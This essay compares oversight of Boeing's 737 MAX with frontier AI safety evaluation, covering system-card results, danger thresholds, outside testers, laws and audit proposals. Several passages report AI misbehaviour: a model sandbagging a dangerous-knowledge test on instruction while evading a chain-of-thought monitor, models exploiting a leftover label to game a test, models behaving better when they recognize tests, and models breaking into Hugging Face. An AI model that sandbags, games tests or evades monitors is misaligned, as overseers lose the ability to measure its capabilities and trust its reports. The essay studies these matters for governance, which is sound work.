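OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for speeding up AI research. Some of these results depend on how the company counts. One biology test has 60 questions and a threshold of 80 percent, or 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, but it refused to answer some questions fully. To be cautious, OpenAI counted another 16 as successes in case the model knew the answers, which raised the total to 54 and put Astra above the threshold.

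Three of the four biology tests for the Critical level were new. OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for these three was difficult, and it relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds. OpenAI thus introduced new standards and judged its model against them in the same report. It had good reason to replace two older tests, though. In one, some versions of the model had used a label the testers left in the software to determine how many correct answers to look for.

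To test Astra's ability to do AI research, staff asked it to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32, which OpenAI said was below its threshold for High.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is harder to deal with. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When staff also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its notes caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the deliberate errors by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

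Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the result is not evidence that it hid any ability in the real tests. But because a model that holds back would look less dangerous than it is, the result weakens the finding that Astra had not crossed the other thresholds, though it does not cast doubt on the Critical rating.

### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, follows a similar process under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could help with known weapons, and the higher, CB-2, covers models that could help with new ones that could be far more destructive. Another threshold covers models that could do much of the work of AI research.

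In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, but not CB-2 or the AI research threshold. (Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September.) Part of its argument was that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released and assessed as posing very low risk from misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had used similar reasoning two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, where it judged that model to be no advance on its most capable one.

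Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves testers from repeating work when the update is modest, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Anthropic became less certain about its models that summer. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

Anthropic can also change the thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company revised its description of CB-2 in 2026. The old wording described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, the model would have to be able to replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the new wording is more specific. But it also seems harder to meet, because a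 model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing such a specialist. A finding of "not CB-2" after the change may therefore be less reassuring than the same finding before it.

In the risk report that covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also weighs the risks against benefits that include its own operation as a frontier AI company. A company is poorly placed to judge how much the world gains from its own success, though a safety-minded one may well do some good by staying at the frontier.

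### What outside testers can see

Some outside organizations, such as Irregular, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, run their own tests on a model. Others review the developer's reasoning. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic (2025) described the review as a trial of a possible future "accountability process", and published it along with a redacted version of its own report.

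Both kinds of work depend on what the developer provides. To measure what a model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gave one to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. To judge whether a model is deceptive, testers also need to see its chain of thought. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison. The Institute ran out of time to test how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks, although monitoring was the safeguard that had deteriorated.

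OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these limits and the Institute's unfavourable results. But outside testers could only inform the decision to release Astra.

| | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the thresholds | The company | Experts answered a survey about some of the biology tests |
| Who ran the tests | Staff | Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute and four companies that tried to get round the safeguards |
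| Who saw the raw results | Staff; the Safety Advisory Group reviewed their reports | Testers saw the results of their own tests; the public saw summaries |
| Who could overrule the decision | The leadership could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's committee could delay the launch | Nobody before release |

### What the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over these companies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following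 a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions.

The EU rules have already affected what companies assess. The Astra system card assesses the model against thresholds for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit the new laws, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the risks that the EU code requires developers to consider.

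The other law OpenAI (2026) names is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and, with each new frontier model, release a report that states how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. It does not set the danger thresholds or require an independent audit, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

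California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, even if no rule has been broken. The protection would therefore cover a tester who thought a model was unsafe despite meeting every threshold in the company's framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for publishing a framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates a state office to oversee developers. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. The value of those audits will depend on whether auditors can see the internal reports and raw test results, and whether they can question a company's thresholds as well as its compliance with them.

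### The voluntary pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, developers promised more outside scrutiny than most of these laws require. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could overcome some of the limits that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute faced, because they could follow a model through its development instead of testing it for a few days before launch. But the evaluators have no power to stop a release, and the companies can withdraw these voluntary promises.

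On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor under the accord could start work well before the Illinois requirement takes effect. However, a company that ignored the auditor's findings would face only embarrassment, unless it had also broken one of the laws.

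## Where the comparison between Boeing and AI developers holds and where it fails

Writers on AI began citing Boeing within a year of the second MAX crash, mostly as a warning against letting companies check their own products. The warning is reasonable, but several of these writers get facts about the case wrong. They also tend to overlook that Boeing's representatives were using the FAA's power. AI developers mostly have no such power, so some of the lessons apply to them only indirectly.

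### Was Boeing regulating itself?

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, described Boeing's arrangement as self-regulation and proposed an alternative for AI. A government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it, and AI companies would have to hire one of them. (Both authors had ties to OpenAI at the time.)

The Inspector General's audits show how thin the FAA's supervision had been. A 2015 audit found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the FAA's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. An earlier audit found 45 cases between 2005 and 2008 in which the FAA missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In one case, there was no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on a new engine component.

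These facts support the claim that supervision was weak, but they are poorer evidence against the ODA because the 45 cases date from before the programme took full effect in 2009. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that the older system of individually appointed engineers had problems too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for outside auditors with access to confidential material. It states that Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX". The better figure is 87 percent of the MAX's certification tasks, which is still high enough to support the argument.

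A bigger problem for the argument is that, by their account, managers who put the manufacturer's timeline first often overruled technical experts. In the dispute over the MAX's rudder cables, both the experts and the managers who overruled them worked for the FAA. The experts were already independent of Boeing, but they lost because they had no power to stop the certification. An outside auditor could easily end up in the same position.

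Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that test AI models or certify products, and some of those organizations would gain business from the proposal. These authors also know better than most what outside testers cannot see.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with Boeing, NASA before the *Challenger* disaster and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept departures from safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper identifies four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that gets lost between departments, and the erosion of independent oversight. It treats Boeing as the clearest example of eroded oversight and argues that AI companies repeat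 the pattern when they assess their own models.

Pressure and lost information describe the MAX case well, but false confidence is a weaker fit for MCAS. The MCAS software was new, so Boeing had no history of harmless malfunctions to get used to, and the MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before the first crash. The door-plug failure is a better example of false confidence, because Boeing's process for recording removed parts had caused trouble for years and the factory kept working in much the same way.

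The paper also suggests that MCAS came to depend on a single angle-of-attack sensor as Boeing expanded it, but an authorized representative had asked about that dependence three months before the 2016 redesign. The redesign removed a separate check on g-force.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases that had ended in disaster, so the cases can show how organizations drift but not how often drift leads to an accident. They suggest testing whether AI companies are drifting by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks. Loosening the rules after a competitor's release points to drift, while changes that follow new safety evidence point to learning. This is a good idea but would be hard to apply. In 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, making it more specific and apparently harder to meet, and a reader could count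 that change as either drift or learning.

### Access without independence

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, took a more hopeful lesson from aviation in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They proposed that AI companies set up internal audit teams to list the ways a product could fail, collect its documentation, test it and recommend whether to launch it. These teams could see training data and unfinished models, which companies usually keep from outsiders. But Raji and colleagues conceded that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit".

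The MAX illustrates both points. Some of Boeing's authorized representatives knew that a ten-second delay by a pilot could be catastrophic, but there is no evidence that they told the FAA.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes making internal auditors more independent by having them report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check, and by letting them bring in outside specialists. A Boeing vice president ran the company's certification unit during the MAX programme, so a separate reporting line to the board would have been an improvement. It might not have been enough, since Ed Pierson wrote to every member of Boeing's board between the two crashes and got no reply.

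The paper misuses the Boeing case when it says that audits of the MAX found systematic failures to follow documented procedures, which contributed to "fatal incidents". It cites the FAA's updates on the 2024 door-plug failure, in which nobody died. MCAS did contribute to deaths, but the Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process in that case. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed procedures might have caught the problem with the door plug's removal records, but would probably have passed MCAS.

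### The power that Boeing borrowed

| Feature | Airliners in the United States | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The FAA | Developers set their own danger thresholds; the EU code lists risks to consider |
| Who finds compliance | FAA engineers, or company employees acting for the FAA | The developer; Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028 |
| Approval before release | Required for each design and each finished aircraft | Not required in the United States or the EU |
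| Duty to disclose test results | Makers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including failures they expect to be hazardous | California requires a published report on each new frontier model; the European Commission can demand documents |
| Assessors' independence | The company pays them, but the FAA approves each one and supervisors may not interfere | The company pays and chooses its own; the EU code calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions |
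| Accident investigation | The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA and the industry | No equivalent body; developers must report serious incidents in the EU and California |
| Whistleblower protection | Federal law covers reports of suspected violations | California covers reports of specific and substantial dangers |
| Power to ground or withdraw | The FAA can ground a fleet or refuse a single aircraft | The European Commission can order a withdrawal; no US federal agency has a general power to do so |

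The most important difference is that Boeing's assessors got their authority from the FAA. When an authorized representative found that part of the MAX complied with the rules, the finding counted as the FAA's own. The agency could have made the finding itself, and it could reverse the finding or take back the power to make it. It took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

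A frontier AI developer that judges its own model safe acts only on its own authority. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concluded that US agencies can regulate particular uses of AI, such as in aircraft, but that none has authority to restrict frontier AI at its source. The White House accord of September 2026 did not change this, because nobody can enforce it in court.

Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of Boeing's certification unit, and a supervisor who interferes with a member's work can face a personal fine. OpenAI did not need a regulator's consent when it reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026. Prosecutors could charge Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because the company had given false information to an agency that had a decision to make. An AI developer can break the law by publishing a false statement about its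 model, but no official relies on that statement to decide whether the public may use the model.

The term "self-certification" fairly describes AI practice, although defenders of the FAA's system reject it for Boeing. Barkett and colleagues' term "erosion" is less accurate for AI, which had little independent oversight to erode. After the crashes, Congress could strengthen an existing system by restoring controls that the FAA had given up. A government that wants similar control over AI would first have to create the authority and decide what counts as safe.

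The newest AI laws are a partial exception. Clark and Hadfield describe management-based regulation, in which a company writes its own plan for handling risks and the law penalizes it for not following the plan. California's law works much like this and makes self-assessment a legal duty, but the state makes no finding of its own that it could delegate to the company.

### Money, competition and expertise

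In both industries the company pays most of the people who assess its product, and may lose a great deal if they find a problem. Boeing would have owed Southwest a discount on every MAX if the FAA had required simulator training. AI developers compete to release better models, and a finding that a model is dangerous can delay a launch.

Barkett and colleagues write that competition has already reversed the burden of proof at AI companies, so that people who urge caution must prove their case. But OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its strictest cybersecurity rating on mixed evidence and paused some of the model's training, which is evidence against such a broad claim.

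Commercial pressure at Boeing did most of its harm through small decisions, such as describing MCAS as part of an older system, rather than through open debate about releasing an unsafe aircraft. The equivalent decisions at an AI company are how to word a threshold, which tests to replace and how to count a refused answer. OpenAI made the cautious choice of counting some refusals against Astra, but outsiders know this only because the company disclosed it.

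Governments also have trouble matching the companies' expertise. The Inspector General's 2021 report found that the FAA was still struggling with "limited engineering resources", as Insurance Journal (2021) put it. The gap is probably wider for AI. Clark and Hadfield noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. Brundage and colleagues add that agencies cannot match private salaries, and so argue for private auditors under public oversight.

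A public body can find something a company missed without matching the company in every respect. The UK AI Security Institute designed its own test of whether Astra would attack outside targets, and got a worse result than OpenAI had. The FAA's engineers missed the danger of MCAS mainly because Boeing had not told them enough about it. More engineers would have helped only if Boeing had shared its internal results with them.

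### What aviation can measure and AI cannot

Aviation has a much clearer standard for what counts as safe enough than AI development does. Raji and colleagues cite the requirement that a critical system fail no more than once in a billion hours and a record of about one commercial accident in two million flights. No AI developer can give a comparable figure for the chance that its model will help cause a catastrophe.

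However, engineers calculate aviation's billion-hour figure rather than measuring it. They combine the known failure rates of parts, such as sensors, with assumptions about how the parts and the pilots will behave. A tester would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system met the standard. That would take around 200 years if all 4,800 MAXs in the FAA's projected fleet flew 3,000 hours a year.

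MCAS shows how such a calculation can go wrong. There was little evidence for the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing also rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major", so the billion-hour standard did not apply.

AI testers cannot yet do even an imperfect version of this calculation, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Raji and colleagues note that it is hard to interpret a model's internal numbers, or to change one thing without affecting others. Testers can measure common failures directly. By the same statistics, after about 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, if the tests resemble real use.

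deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, builds a proposed system of AI regulation around that proviso. A claim of safety would apply only to one exact configuration of a model, including its instructions and tools, and to a stated mixture of uses. It would have a limit on the failure rate and an expiry date. Any change to the configuration would invalidate the claim until someone tested it again.

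Both industries need a rule that a significant change to a system cancels earlier findings about it, though AI companies would have to apply it much more often. An approved aircraft design is in principle fixed, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. The rule would still have helped with the MAX, because its design was changing while the FAA was certifying it and the engineers responsible kept working from an old description of MCAS.

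A greater difficulty for AI is that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. deVadoss gives a formula for the effect. Suppose a model fails in 10 percent of real cases, recognizes half of all tests, and fails 80 percent less often in the tests it recognizes. The auditor will measure a failure rate of 6 percent. If the legal limit is 8 percent, more tests make the auditor more likely to wrongly pass the model.

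Unlike an aircraft, the people in an aviation test can behave differently because they know they are being tested. Test pilots know which fault is coming, and Senate investigators alleged that Boeing staff had coached pilots before a 2020 simulator test of their reaction times.

deVadoss's answer is to test the model on real work. An auditor would secretly choose a random sample of future uses, publish an encrypted record of the choice so that nobody could alter it, and judge the results afterwards. The model would have no way to tell which uses counted. This could work well for frequent, minor failures, as long as someone independent of the company judged them. It is no help in deciding whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe, because the public would already be using the model when the audit began. The paper's own evidence comes entirely from simulated data, so nobody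 knows how the method would perform on a real system.

### Independent auditors and who pays them

Clark and Hadfield imagine how their proposal might have worked for the MAX. One or more aircraft makers would have set up a separate safety company, supervised by the FAA. The company's goals might have included ensuring that typical pilots could learn to fly a new aircraft within a day. Its engineers would have examined MCAS and tested it with ordinary pilots, without pressure from Boeing managers to hurry.

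Tests with ordinary pilots would have been valuable. But the one-day goal is uncomfortably close to Boeing's goal of keeping training short, which gave people a reason to play down MCAS. An auditor with that goal would need to be as free to report that a day was not enough as to report that it was.

The auditor would also depend on its customers. Clark and Hadfield illustrate this danger with credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the 1970s the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging the companies they rated, and their ratings failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis. Clark and Hadfield cite research finding that Standard & Poor's, after errors damaged its reputation, recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

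The paper gives a more encouraging example, an international programme in which private auditors inspect medical device makers and officials sometimes observe the inspections. By August 2018 it had 14 auditing organizations and 2,711 manufacturers, so an auditor could probably afford to lose a customer. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and the same is true of large airliners, so an auditor that lost one of these companies as a customer might lose much of its income.

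Brundage and colleagues recognize the problem and want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to accept standard terms so that they cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The simplest would be for a regulator to collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Boeing's experience suggests that how auditors are paid matters more than their formal status, since the expert panel that reported in February 2024 found that the company could still retaliate against its representatives through their pay.

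### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators, who would see a model throughout its development instead of for a few days before launch. This would address the FAA's main weakness in overseeing the MAX, which was that its engineers saw too little of the work and saw it too late.

Boeing's own representatives were fully embedded in the company, but access alone did not lead them to warn the FAA. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer would not be employed by it, which should help. They would also need permission to take a concern to a regulator or the public without first asking the developer. Their postings would need time limits, because people who work alongside a company for years can come to share its view of what is reasonable. According to Clark and Hadfield, some FAA staff complained in 2012 that their managers were too close to Boeing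 after the managers rejected a recommendation to remove an administrator of Boeing's certification unit.

Evaluators also have to know where to look. FAA inspectors audited the Renton factory dozens of times in a year without recording anything about the instructions on removing parts, although the agency's files contained repeated evidence of problems with them. An evaluator inside an AI company should therefore be able to read past incident reports and choose what to test, instead of working through a list the developer prepared.

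### Government review before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get government approval both to train and to deploy a frontier model, which would be something like a type certificate for AI. But companies can negotiate with an approving agency. The paper's notes cite reports that Boeing had pressed the FAA to relax the MAX's requirements for crew alerts.

The FAA's record offers limited support for direct government review. The agency at first kept the review of MCAS for itself but still did not understand the software. It also certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft that was missing four bolts. When it recertified the MAX in 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself and the aircraft became safer, but by then it knew what was wrong. Government review works much better when reviewers know what to look for, and with a new AI model they often will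 not.

An agency with strong powers does not always use them. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), two senior House Democrats, complained to the Inspector General about the FAA's reluctance to consider civil penalties over the MAX. Later that year, the FAA (2022) was still planning how to fix weaknesses that several audits had identified in its oversight of certification.

An AI regulator would also have less time to examine each product. The FAA took just over five years to certify the MAX, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate, based on 2024 data, that a major AI model appears about every 110 days. A regulator could not examine each model as the FAA examines an airliner, so it would have to concentrate on those that are clearly more capable than their predecessors. It would also have to decide in advance how to handle disagreement among its own staff. Barkett and colleagues recommend that managers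 answer safety objections in writing. The FAA's engineers got no written answer on the substance of their objection to the rudder cables.

### Disclosure and investigation

The Boeing case probably supports mandatory disclosure more than any other remedy. The ten-second result was specific, and Boeing did not have to give it to the FAA. An FAA engineer who had seen it would have had good reason to question both the single sensor and the assumption about pilots.

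For AI, an equivalent rule would cover any test suggesting that a model might have crossed a danger threshold, the assumptions behind any finding that it had not, and any important change after the tests. California's public reports are too general for this. As Brundage and colleagues point out, some details could help attackers, so developers should share them confidentially with a regulator or auditor instead of publishing them. The regulator must then read them, because having the information is not enough. The FAA had plenty of information about Boeing's removal process, but it dealt with each case separately and the problem kept recurring.

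Barkett and colleagues also want a body for AI incidents modelled on the NTSB, which investigates accidents independently and publishes its findings. The NTSB criticized both Boeing and the FAA for the door-plug failure, and the FAA might have been slow to criticize itself. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published its own report and METR published a brief independent one. These were useful, but no public body had a standing duty to establish what happened. An AI investigator would also need a rule requiring companies to keep records. The NTSB never learned who closed the door plug, partly because Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days.

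### Protected reporting

California's AI law protects whistleblowers more broadly than AIR21, the federal aviation law, in one important respect. AIR21 covers reports of suspected violations, while the California law also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger that breaks no rule.

AIR21 is broader in other respects. It applies nationwide and covers employees of contractors and suppliers, such as Richard Cuevas, who repaired 787s for a contractor. California's law protects employees who work on these risks, so it may not cover a contractor, or an engineer in another department who notices a problem. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes only to a journalist.

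Better protection alone would not have brought out the warnings about MCAS. The representatives who raised concerns received answers from colleagues and had no duty to go further. Barkett and colleagues suggest an anonymous, no-fault system like the one NASA runs for aviation, which may be more useful to people in that position than a right to sue after losing a job. Engineers could report a doubt without accusing anyone, and analysts outside the company could notice if several people shared it.

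The Boeing reports that led to action were mostly about something an outsider could check, such as a badly drilled hole. A claim about an AI model could be just as easy to check if the developer had kept the test and the exact version of the model, because someone else could rerun the test. If the company had replaced or altered that version, the whistleblower might have only their word, as Santiago Paredes does about defects on fuselages that left the factory years ago.

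### Would delegation make AI oversight stricter?

AI developers in the United States face less control than Boeing did under delegation, which Boeing's critics often treat as the worst way to oversee a dangerous product. Almost all the controls in a similar system would be new to AI companies. If Congress required a licence for the most capable models and let approved employees of the developers make some of the findings, the regulator would set the danger thresholds, approve each assessor and receive the test results. It could also punish managers who interfered, keep the hardest questions for its own staff and take back the delegated ones if a company abused its position.

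Delegation would also bring Boeing's conflict of interest into the new system. AI developers would still pay the employees who judge their models, but those employees would now act on the government's behalf, so customers and courts might trust their conclusions more than the evidence justified. Clark and Hadfield describe how this happened with credit ratings, which regulators wrote into so many rules that they could no longer credibly threaten to withdraw a rating agency's approval. The FAA has been in a similar position with Boeing. It took back particular tasks but never cancelled the company's ODA, because it lacked the staff to do all the work itself.

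An AI regulator would start out weaker than the FAA, which had certified aircraft for decades before it handed so much of the work to Boeing. A new agency that delegated from its first day might never learn to do the assessments itself, and would then be unable to tell when a company had done them badly.

Supervised delegation would be stricter than present American practice if the regulator built up its own expertise first. The regulator could begin by reserving for itself the finding that a model has not crossed a danger threshold, because developers gain most from that finding and a test proves least when it finds no danger. Companies could take on routine work, such as repeating established tests after a minor update, once the regulator had run those tests itself and knew what a bad result looked like.
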